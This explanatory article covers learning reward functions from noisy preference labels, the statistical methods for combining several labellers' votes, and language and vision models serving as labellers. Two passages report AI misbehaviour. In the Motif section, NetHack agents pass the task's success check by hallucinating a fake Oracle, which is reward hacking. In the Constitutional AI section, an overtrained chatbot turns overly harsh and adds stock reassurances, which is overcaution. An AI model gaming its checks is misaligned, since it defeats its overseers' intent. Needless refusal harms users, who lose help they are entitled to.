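# Combining noisy preference labels from AI models to learn reward functions

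## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what a wrong label does to it

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot or software agent from judgements such as "this attempt was better than that one". A labeller compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. A neural network learns from these comparisons to give behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and the agent trains to maximise it. People originally made the comparisons, but since about 2022 language models and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text and answer in text, have increasingly replaced them. The models' answers are often wrong, so researchers ask several models to compare the same pair and combine their answers. The benefit of combining them depends on how much damage a wrong answer does, which depends on how the reward is learned from comparisons.

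### Why not just write the reward down?

When a robot arm is learning to open a door, its state at each moment consists of the angles of its joints, the position of the handle, and how far the door is open. An action is a small movement of each joint, and the policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. A reward function gives each state or action a number, and the return is the sum of those numbers over an attempt, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to make the return as high as possible.

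The simplest reward function for a robot arm learning to open a door is 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm almost never opens the door, so it gets almost no reward to learn from and learns slowly. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives this slowness as the main drawback of such sparse rewards. Engineers therefore add terms, such as rewards for reaching and turning the handle and a penalty for hitting the frame, and each term needs a weight. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes the problem of weighting collision penalties on robots. If the weight is too low, the robot moves unsafely, but if it is too high, the robot avoids all contact. In a simulated button-pressing task with a deliberately inflated penalty, an existing training method produced robots that never touched the button. The general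 difficulty, according to *RDA* (2026), is that one number has to encode several competing aims. A reward that doesn't match what its designer wants is called misspecified, and an agent will still maximise it.

### From comparisons to numbers

People can often recognise a good attempt without being able to write a formula for one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which was better. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

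The step from comparisons to rewards runs through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the reward model's score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

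The probability depends only on the gap between the two sums. If the gap is $\Delta$, the formula reduces to $P = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and $\Delta$ is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. Suppose clip A shows the arm pulling the handle and clip B shows it scraping the frame. If their predicted rewards sum to 3 and 1, the gap is 2, and the model predicts that the labeller will choose A with probability 0.88.

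Training compares such predictions with the labels through the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\big[\,y\ln P + (1-y)\ln(1-P)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the labeller chose the first segment and 0 if the second. A label for A costs 0.13 here and a label for B costs 2.13. The force with which one label pushes on the gap is the distance between $y$ and $P$, so the label for A widens the gap with a force of 0.12 while the label for B narrows it with a force of 0.88. One wrong label therefore pulls about seven times as hard as one right label. The two forces balance when 88% of the labels on such pairs favour A. The reward model thus settles on whatever gap reproduces the share of labels it receives, and it has no other access to the truth.

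Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) proved in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that if the labeller's choices follow the formula, a neural network trained this way on enough comparisons recovers the true reward up to an added constant. The constant cancels when the two segments are equally long. Most preference-based methods still fit rewards this way, according to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025).

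Labellers do not always choose one clip over the other. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which sets $y$ to 0.5, or as impossible to compare, which drops the pair. The distinction matters because the loss for a label of 0.5 is lowest when the two sums are equal, so training on it moves them closer together. An "undecided" that means "I could not see the latch" is no evidence that the clips are equally good, so that pair ought to be dropped. Li and colleagues also discard real ties, on the grounds that they add no signal that separates the clips, whereas Christiano and colleagues found them informative as long as they were not too common.

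### The PEBBLE training loop

Much of the later work on robots builds on *PEBBLE* (2021), an algorithm by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel. An untrained robot arm only twitches, and a labeller can convey very little by comparing twitches, so PEBBLE starts without labels. For roughly the first 10,000 steps, the arm earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, which produces varied behaviour for the labeller to compare.

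In simulated arm tasks, the loop then pauses for labelling every 5,000 steps, cuts 25-step clips from the stored experience and draws a large batch of candidate pairs. Three reward networks each predict which clip in each pair the labeller will prefer. The pairs on which they disagree most go to the labeller, 50 or 100 at a time, up to a total of 10,000 or 20,000. The loop then retrains the networks on all the labels collected so far.

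PEBBLE then rescores all of its stored experience with the new model, because the existing rewards came from an older version. The policy trains on the rescored experience and on fresh attempts, which supply new clips, and the cycle repeats. Rescoring makes training more stable, but it also spreads the effect of a wrong label beyond its own pair. After the next refit, the wrong label changes the score of every similar moment in the store, and through the policy it changes which clips the labeller sees next.

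### Scripted teachers

Testing such a loop with people is slow, and nobody can look up a person's true reward to check the result. Researchers therefore take a task with a known reward, hide that reward from the agent, and let a program label each pair by comparing the clips' summed true rewards. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turns this scripted teacher into a benchmark by adding one flaw at a time. Oracle always chooses correctly. Stoc chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Mistake flips 10% of its answers. Equal declares a tie when the two sums are close, and Skip declines to label a pair when neither clip earns much reward. Myopic gives less weight to earlier steps, so the first step of a 25-step clip counts about 8% as much as the last.

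PEBBLE and an older method both learned well from Oracle, Equal and Skip, but often poorly from Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that gave wrong answers. On a simulated four-legged walker, Equal and Skip, which could declare ties or skip pairs, even beat Oracle, which always chose. This favours letting AI labellers abstain, but the result is not firm. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on the same walker, and PEBBLE's average return was 620 with perfect labels, 743 with ties and 776 with skips. The perfect-label runs had a standard deviation of 194, which is larger than either gap.

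B-Pref found that when PEBBLE chose pairs by its networks' uncertainty, it got the best returns on the walker but also sent the Equal teacher more near-ties than it did under other schemes. If labelling accuracy rises with the gap in true reward, as Sun and colleagues assume, labellers are most likely to make mistakes on near-ties. Choosing pairs by uncertainty may therefore increase the share of wrong labels, even when it improves returns.

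*Preference Transformer* (2023) measured how well scripted teachers agree with people, found real disagreement, and warned that tests using only scripted teachers can mislead. Scripted teachers are still useful for setting the error rate exactly and observing its effects.

### What a fixed rate of flipped labels does

Let $p$ be the probability that an honest labeller prefers A to B, and let a fraction $e$ of all labels come out flipped, whatever the pair. A label for A arises either from an unflipped preference for A or from a flipped preference for B, so its observed probability is

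$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $e = 0.2$, this gives $q = 0.77$. Since the reward model fits the share of labels it receives, the gap it learns falls from $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ to $\ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.21$. Because $q - 0.5 = (1-2e)(p-0.5)$, $q$ is on the same side of one half as $p$ whenever $e$ is below one half, so the order is preserved. However, the gaps shrink, and large gaps shrink the most.

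| True probability that A wins | True gap | Learned gap, 10% flipped | Learned gap, 20% flipped | Learned gap, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.82 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

With 20% of labels flipped, the learned reward gap between two clips can't exceed $\ln 4 = 1.39$, however much better one clip is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for wrong labels by building into the model's predictions the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so this is the formula above with $e = 0.05$. If the assumed $e$ is right, the learned reward keeps its true scale.

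Shrinking the rewards without changing their order does not affect a single choice. Sun and colleagues point out that picking the best of several finished answers needs only the right ranking. Shrinkage can matter for the arm opening the door, because the arm adds up rewards over time. Suppose a strong pull has a true reward of 4 and a weak tug has 1.5, so one pull beats two tugs, 4 to 3. If the labeller compares single steps with an idle step worth 0, and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the learned rewards are 1.32 for the pull and 0.80 for the tug. Two tugs now total 1.6, so the best plan changes from one pull to two tugs even though the steps keep their order.

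Other kinds of noise do less harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers a labeller who perceives every difference in return as half its real size, so a pair that would have been labelled correctly 90% of the time is labelled correctly only 75% of the time. The learned reward is then the true reward at half scale, and the pull still outweighs the tugs, 2 to 1.5, even though this labeller makes more errors on many pairs than one with a 20% flip rate. Learning does require more labels, however, and performance fell at this noise level in a small gridworld test.

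Flips also increase the number of labels needed. A flip rate of $e$ multiplies the better clip's expected margin by $1-2e$, so detecting that margin takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate, 6.3 times at 30%, and 25 times at 40%.

Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE at several of these rates. On a task where an arm presses a button, it succeeded in 100% of attempts with perfect labels, 93.1% with 10% of labels flipped, and 22.0% with 30% flipped, even though the 30% run used 20,000 labels, twice as many as the 10% run. On a two-legged walker, the return fell from 877 to 749 to 431 across the same rates. By the rough count above, the 30% runs needed four times as many labels as the 10% runs but had only twice as many, so they were likely to fall short. I doubt this shortage explains the whole drop, since a network can also memorise flipped labels,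 and a distorted reward leads the arm to produce less useful clips. Cheng and colleagues also show that if the learned reward is off by $\delta$ per step on average, the estimated value of the policy's actions can be off by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, or $100\delta$ at the usual $\gamma = 0.99$.

Wrong labels do less harm when labels are plentiful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that a scaling trend seen with noiseless labels still held, though a little less cleanly, when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong. However, those errors followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so they fell mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label matters least. For reward models that score text, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracies on the RewardBench test of 0.804 with a quarter of the training labels replaced by random ones,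 0.757 with half replaced, and 0.532, near chance, with all of them replaced. Both results concern the reward model or its training data at a fixed size, and neither involves a robot gathering new clips under a distorted reward.

Real error rates can reach the harmful range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most human annotation noise between 5% and 20%. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no robotics background to judge backflips, and the students disagreed with an expert-written reward on nearly 40% of pairs. Some of that disagreement may come from different opinions about what makes a good backflip.

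All of this assumes that the labeller is equally likely to err on every pair. Suppose instead that the camera hides the latch in a tenth of the pairs, and that in those pairs the labeller mistakes a hand resting on the handle for a hand turning it 70% of the time. For such a pair with $p = 0.95$, the formula gives $q = 0.32$, and the learned gap is −0.75. The reward model ranks resting above turning, and more labels of the same kind only make this wrong ranking more certain. If the labeller errs on 5% of the other pairs, the overall error rate is 11.5%, about the same as that of the Mistake teacher, whose errors don't reverse any rankings. Li and colleagues use the term "feature-dependent noise" for errors that depend on the content of the clips.

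## Before AI labellers: combining the answers of unreliable people

If one person mislabels too many pairs, the simplest remedy is to show each pair to several people and take the majority answer. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a jury that votes by majority reaches the right verdict. Later statisticians worked out how to combine the votes when some jurors are more reliable than others and nobody knows which.

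### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem requires every voter to have the same probability of being right, above one half. It also requires the voters' errors to be independent, so that learning one voter got a question wrong doesn't change the chance that another did. Under these conditions, the majority of an odd number of voters is right more often as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

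Suppose each labeller independently picks the better clip 70% of the time. With three labellers, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five labellers this rises to 83.7%, and with nine to 90.1%. If each labeller is right less than half the time, adding labellers makes the majority less accurate. When each is right only 30% of the time, the majority of nine is right 9.9% of the time.

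Voting gives better labels, but it isn't always the best use of the labellers' time. By the rough count given earlier, one person who errs 30% of the time must label about 6.3 pairs to convey as much as one perfect label. Three such people voting need only 3.1 pairs, but that takes 9.3 labels, and nine people need 1.6 pairs and 14 labels. If new clips are freely available, the same people do better by each labelling different pairs. Voting makes more sense when labels are cheap or when the scale of the reward matters. With 30% of labels flipped, the learned gap between two clips can't exceed 0.85, while nine votes per pair raise that limit to 2.21.

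Independence is the harder condition to meet. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls these shared influences common causes and notes that they usually push voters' errors in the same direction. For people watching clips of a robot, the camera angle is a common cause. In the earlier example, the camera hides the latch in a tenth of the pairs, and labellers err on 70% of those and 5% of the rest.

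| Number of labellers | Majority accuracy if errors were independent | Majority accuracy with the hidden latch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 96.3% | 91.5% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 90.0% |

Going from three labellers to nine makes the labels slightly worse. The extra votes remove the few remaining errors on the clear pairs, but they make a wrong majority more likely on the pairs with a hidden latch. Adding voters makes the majority more reliable only on pairs where a typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

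### Weighting the better labellers

Condorcet also assumed that everyone is equally likely to be right. Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (0.324), if the strong labeller and exactly one weak one are right (0.432), or if the two weak ones overrule a mistake by the strong one (0.036). The total is 79.2%, so adding two better-than-chance labellers makes the labels worse than the strong labeller's alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unequal competence is the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better.

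The better procedure is to weight the votes, and the right weights follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose clips A and B are equally likely beforehand to be the better one. A labeller with accuracy $p$ votes for A with probability $p$ if A is better and $1-p$ if B is better. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by $p/(1-p)$, and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. If errors are independent, the factors from different labellers multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

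$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A better}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{B better}\mid\text{votes})} = \sum_i x_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if labeller $i$ chose A and −1 if they chose B. The best decision is A when the sum is positive and B when it is negative. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, point out that each person's weight depends only on their own accuracy, whoever else is in the group.

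The 90% labeller gets a weight of $\ln 9 = 2.20$ and each 60% labeller gets 0.41. The two weak labellers together have 0.81, so the strong one always outvotes them and the group is right 90% of the time. It would take six 60% labellers, all in agreement, to overrule the strong one. Weak votes can still be useful, as in one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, where two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The best member alone is right 90% of the time, a plain majority 87.7%, and the weighted vote 92.7%, because the three weak members break the tie when the strong two disagree. A labeller who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

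The sum also measures confidence. If the 90% labeller chooses A and both 60% labellers choose B, the sum is 1.39, which means an 80% chance that A is better. A reward model can train on that probability, with $y = 0.8$ in the loss, instead of treating A as the certain winner.

All of this assumes that voters' errors are independent. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of three in which one unidentified member is always wrong and the other two are each usually right. A unanimous verdict from this group must be wrong, and no set of weights can reproduce that rule. They also put nine voters into three such groups, with each voter right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of all nine is right 88.6% of the time, but taking the majority in each group and then the majority of those three results is right 90.5% of the time. For correlated voters, they suggest sorting people into blocs that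 tend to err together, finding the best rule for each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as a single voter.

### Dawid and Skene: finding the weights without an answer key

Log-odds weights depend on each labeller's accuracy, and the obvious way to measure it is to test labellers on pairs with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate accuracy without known answers. They were working on patient records, which contain errors even where nobody can establish the patient's true response.

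Their model treats the true label of each item as a hidden quantity. Its other parts are how common each true label is and a table of error probabilities for each labeller, usually called a confusion matrix. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) sets out these parts in modern form. For preference labels, the matrix has two rows, which give the probability of each answer when the first clip is better and when the second clip is better.

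The two rows matter if a labeller favours one side. Suppose someone picks the first clip 95% of the time when it is better and 35% of the time when it is worse. Their vote for the first clip multiplies the odds that it is better by $0.95/0.35 \approx 2.7$, and their vote for the second multiplies the odds that the second is better by $0.65/0.05 = 13$. A single accuracy figure of 80% would give both votes a factor of 4.

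Given the true labels, anyone could fill in the matrices by counting. Given the matrices, Bayes' rule would supply the true labels. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they alternated between the two, using a general procedure called expectation-maximisation, or EM:

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as its provisional true label.
2. Estimate each labeller's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional labels.
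3. Use those error rates to compute the probability of each true label, by Bayes' rule.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities as the provisional labels, so that a pair with a 90% chance of A counts as nine tenths of an A. Stop when the numbers settle.

The table below shows one round for five people and eight pairs. To keep the arithmetic short, it assumes A and B are equally common and gives each person one accuracy instead of a full matrix. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) also uses one accuracy per person.

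| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Majority | Chance that A is better, after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | B | A | A | 97% |
| 2 | B | B | A | B | A | B | 3% |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | A | A | 99% |
| 4 | B | B | B | A | A | B | 3% |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | A | A | 99% |
| 6 | B | B | B | B | A | B | 1% |
| 7 | A | A | A | A | A | A | 99.6% |
| 8 | A | A | B | B | B | B | 91% |

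Ana and Ben match the majority on seven pairs out of eight, so their estimated accuracy is 87.5% and each of their votes multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by 7. Cal, Dee and Eve match it on five, which gives them an accuracy of 62.5% and a factor of 5/3. On pair 8, the odds in favour of A are $7^2/(5/3)^3 = 10.6$, or a 91% chance, so the label changes from B, the majority's choice, to A. The next count raises Ana and Ben's estimated accuracy to 97% and lowers the others' to 51%. Further rounds take these figures to 100% and 50%. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that once the estimates are fixed, the method is equivalent to a weighted vote.

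Eight pairs are far too few to establish that Ana and Ben never make mistakes. Pullin and colleagues report that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. They avoid this by starting from a weak assumption that labellers are right 60% of the time, which carries as much weight as roughly eight imaginary ratings. Gao and Zhou keep the estimates slightly away from 0 and 1, because an estimate that reaches either value stays there.

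A more serious weakness of the example is that the table doesn't show why Ana and Ben agree on every pair. They could both be experts, they could share a blind spot, or one could be copying the other. The model assumes that labellers' errors are independent given the true label, so agreement raises its estimates of their skill. Two labellers who make the same mistakes can therefore get most of the weight, which is worse than a plain majority vote, where they have only two votes. Researchers have since measured shared mistakes of this kind in panels of AI judges.

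The votes also can't show whether the estimated labels are right or all reversed, because the same votes would be equally likely if every true label were the opposite of the estimate and every accuracy $p$ were $1-p$. Gao and Zhou rule out this reversed solution by assuming that labellers are better than chance on average. They prove that the share of wrong labels falls exponentially as labellers join, at a rate of at least half the sum of $(2p-1)^2$ over the labellers. A labeller with 90% accuracy adds 0.64 to that sum and one with 60% accuracy adds 0.04, so by this measure it takes sixteen of the weaker labellers to match one of the stronger. If most labellers guess at random, a majority vote can keep failing however many labellers there are, while the Dawid-Skene labels still converge on the truth.

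That proof doesn't directly apply to preference labels, because Gao and Zhou's starting step works only if one true answer is clearly more common than the other. When the order of the clips is random, "first clip" and "second clip" are equally common. Gao and Zhou also found that majority voting is more robust when the model's assumptions are false.

### GLAD: some pairs are harder than others

Dawid and Skene's method gives a labeller the same error rates on every pair with the same true label. Real pairs vary: a robot that falls over is easy to compare with one that walks, and two slightly different walks are not. A 2009 method called GLAD, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, therefore gives each labeller an ability $\alpha$ and each item a difficulty $1/\beta$. The probability of a correct label is

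$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}.$$

A labeller with $\alpha = 2$ is right 88% of the time on an item with $\beta = 1$ and 62% of the time on a harder one with $\beta = 0.25$. A negative $\alpha$ describes someone who reliably gives the opposite of the right answer. GLAD also uses EM, but it estimates the abilities and difficulties by adjusting them in small steps that increase the likelihood, because they can't be calculated from simple counts.

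Whitehill and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 simulated images and 50 simulated labellers. Half the images were easy, and every labeller got those right. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but it must have been the other way round, since majority voting would hardly ever be wrong if almost all the labellers were good.

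GLAD does better because it gives little credit for getting easy images right. Averaged over the easy and hard halves, a bad labeller looks 77% accurate and a good one 97.5%, so weighting by average accuracy gives the good one about three times the weight. On the hard images, where the labellers disagree, the good one should get about 18 times the weight, and GLAD comes closer to that ratio. An image's difficulty scales every vote on it equally, so it can't change which side wins. It affects only the confidence in the result and, across many images, the estimates of each labeller's ability.

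GLAD also beat majority voting with real people as labellers. Twenty workers hired online judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, which is hard even for trained coders. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for majority voting. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds further terms to this approach, including one for how easily labellers can guess an item's label.

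GLAD doesn't solve the problem of the hidden latch, though. As an item becomes harder, GLAD's formula lowers a competent labeller's chance of being right towards 50%, but never below it. So if most competent labellers choose the same wrong answer, the item looks like an easy one for which that answer is correct.

### Reliability from agreement rates alone

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to rank labellers without an answer key or repeated rounds. A vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as −1. The average product of two labellers' votes is then the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the two labellers err independently and A and B are equally often the better clip, this average is $(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$.

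Suppose labellers 1 and 2 agree on 66% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. The average products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2p_1-1)^2 = 0.64$, so labeller 1 is right 90% of the time. The same arithmetic gives 70% for labeller 2 and 60% for labeller 3.

With more labellers, there are more agreement rates than unknown accuracies, and the rates never fit perfectly. Parisi and colleagues therefore compute the lead eigenvector of the matrix of covariances between labellers, which is roughly the list of numbers whose pairwise products best match the covariances. Their method, the spectral meta-learner, uses each labeller's entry both to rank the labeller and to weight their vote. The weights are proportional to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the labeller's accuracy. This approximates the log-odds weight well for weak labellers but gives too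 little weight to strong ones. For example, a 90% accurate labeller gets 4 times the weight of a 60% accurate one, when the optimum is 5.4 times.

| Method | What it estimates from the votes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing | Labellers are equally accurate and better than chance, with independent errors |
| Log-odds weights | Nothing, because the accuracies come from elsewhere | Errors are independent, and the accuracies hold for every pair |
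| Dawid-Skene | Each labeller's confusion matrix | Errors are independent given the true label, and pairs with the same true label are equally hard |
| GLAD | Each labeller's ability and each pair's difficulty | Errors are independent given the true label and the difficulty, and hard pairs lead to guessing |
| Spectral meta-learner | One weight per labeller | Errors are independent given the true label, and enough labellers are better than chance to settle which answer is right |

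### Crowd-PrefRL: a crowd trains a robot

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) were, to their knowledge, the first to apply the spectral meta-learner to preference-based reinforcement learning. Their training loop resembles PEBBLE's but trains the policy with a different algorithm. Every member of the crowd labels every selected pair, the spectral method combines the votes into one hard label per pair, and the reward model trains on these labels.

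Chhan and colleagues simulated 300 crowds, 100 each with 7, 11 and 15 members, and compared each crowd's merged labels with the true reward of a simulated two-legged walker. Each member was a scripted teacher with its own degree of randomness, a slight tendency to discount earlier steps, and up to a 20% chance of giving a wrong answer by accident. Most members erred on 15% to 40% of pairs, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had found in people.

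The spectral labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by up to four percentage points. In nearly all crowds they were also more accurate than the best member's labels. The advantage grew with the spread of error rates inside the crowd, as the theory predicts, because weighting members' answers can't help much when all members are equally accurate.

Chhan and colleagues tested whether a few percentage points of label accuracy affect performance by training agents on three movement tasks with labels from two crowds of 15. In the first crowd, the spectral labels had an error rate about four percentage points lower than the majority labels. Agents trained on the spectral labels earned higher returns on all three tasks, and came close to agents trained on perfect labels on two. In the second crowd, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the returns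 differed much less. Chhan and colleagues suggest that small improvements accumulate because better labels early in training lead to a better reward and better behaviour later.

That explanation is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The first crowd came from the favourable end of the range, and the returns are averages over six of ten runs, with the two best and two worst removed. The comparison also holds the number of pairs fixed, so a crowd of 15 uses 15 times as many labels as one person. Close pairs are hard for all the simulated members, but nothing like a bad camera angle leads them all to the same wrong answer.

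Crowd-PrefRL can also reveal when some crowd members have different preferences rather than making errors. In a test with a simulated one-legged hopper, 11 members preferred clips in which it moved forward faster and 4 preferred clips in which it jumped higher. After 25,000 steps of training, the spectral weights separated the two groups at a value near zero. A negative weight reverses a member's vote, so in the merged labels used to train the agent, a minority member's vote for a higher jump would count as a vote against it.

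Finding the groups before merging the votes avoids this. With 150 members split 110 to 40, a standard clustering method applied to the weights found two groups without being told how many to look for. Judged by each group's own goal, merging the votes within each group gave labels with no errors for the majority and about 1% errors for the minority. After 100,000 steps, the same procedure found only one group. By then the hopper had learned to do both things well, so it tended to jump higher in the clips where it also went further, and the two groups chose the same clips.

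## 2022 to 2024: language and vision models take over the labelling

People are slow and expensive labellers, especially when training pauses for new comparisons every few thousand steps. In late 2022, researchers began to replace some of them with language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. AI labels are much cheaper, but they are useful only if the two probabilities are close. Chatbot developers were the first to use them, and other researchers applied them to games in 2023 and robots in 2024.

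### Chatbots: Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people which answers were harmful (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). The chatbot wrote two responses to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. Another language model then received the conversation, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles for choosing between them. The label came from the probabilities this model gave to the answers "(A)" and "(B)", rescaled to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 would give a label of 0.75 in favour of A.

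Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these comparisons and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a reward model. The graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the labelling model reasoned in writing first, its judgements improved, but its probabilities were nearly 0 or 1. Chatbots trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues restricted the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.6 limits the learned reward gap to $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Flipping 40% of labels would impose the same limit but add random errors.

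Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. With too much training, however, it became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human labels more directly. Google's PaLM 2 models judged pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies. Each label again came from the probabilities of the two possible answers, averaged over both orders of presentation. For summaries, the baseline was a model trained only on example summaries. People preferred the AI-label system's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, and the human-label system's 73% of the time. After a correction for length, the figures were 59% and 61%. When people compared the two systems directly, they had no preference.

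The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human labels on 78% of the summary pairs, and its labels cost less than a tenth as much. Two people agree on 73% to 77% of such pairs, but the model's 78% covers only pairs where the human annotator was confident, so the model may have been less reliable than a person.

Both papers also tested averaging several answers from the same model. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from five samples of written reasoning, while Lee and colleagues found that averaging reduced agreement with people. Repeated answers from one model are not independent, because the model's misconceptions affect all of them.

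Newer models have long since overtaken the ones used in these experiments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback has since spread from pairwise labels to evaluating models and to rewards based on written scoring rubrics.

### Motif: comparing messages in a game

NetHack is a computer game in which a player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. Between 10% and 20% of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They prompted it to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse both messages, and choose the first, the second or neither, which counted as a tie. A program searched the reply for the choice, prompted the model again if it found none, and dropped the pair after a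 second failure.

Klissarov and colleagues fitted the reward model before the agent started training and didn't update it afterwards. They set low rewards to zero to reduce noise, and they divided each remaining reward by a power of the number of times its message had already appeared in that game. Without this division, an agent could keep earning rewards by repeating one event.

Agents trained only on this reward got higher game scores than agents trained on the score. Llama 2 favoured messages that suggested progress, so the agent earned a reward for opening a door before finding anything behind it. Larger versions of Llama 2 also produced more successful agents.

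The hardest task was to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both the Motif reward and the task's own reward succeeded in about 30% of games, but they rarely left the first level. They learned to kill a yellow mould and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate, and then stay near a monster until it looked like the Oracle. This passed the game's success check. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never found the trick, because they didn't learn to survive long enough to use it.

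When Klissarov and colleagues reworded Llama 2's prompt without changing its meaning, the agents went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximise the game score. So a small change in the labels can completely change behaviour on one task without affecting performance on another.

### RL-VLM-F: comparing images of a robot's work

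Motif relies on the game to describe events in words. A robot's camera provides no such captions, and it is hard to describe the exact shape of a half-folded cloth in words. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, therefore asked VLMs to compare the images themselves. Their method uses the PEBBLE training loop, with single images in place of clips:

1. The agent practises and stores camera images. In the robot-arm tasks, it pauses for labelling every 4,000 steps.
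2. A program draws 40 random pairs from the stored images.
3. The VLM describes each image and writes down any difference between them in terms of achieving the goal.
4. A second prompt repeats the questions and the written answers. It asks for 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the text is unsure or there is no difference.
5. The program discards the −1 pairs, refits the reward model on the remaining labels, and rescores all stored experience.

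Only the goal description, such as "to open the drawer", changes from task to task. Using separate prompts for the analysis and the label gave better results than a single prompt on three of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. Drawing pairs at random avoids the extra near-ties that PEBBLE's usual way of choosing pairs can produce.

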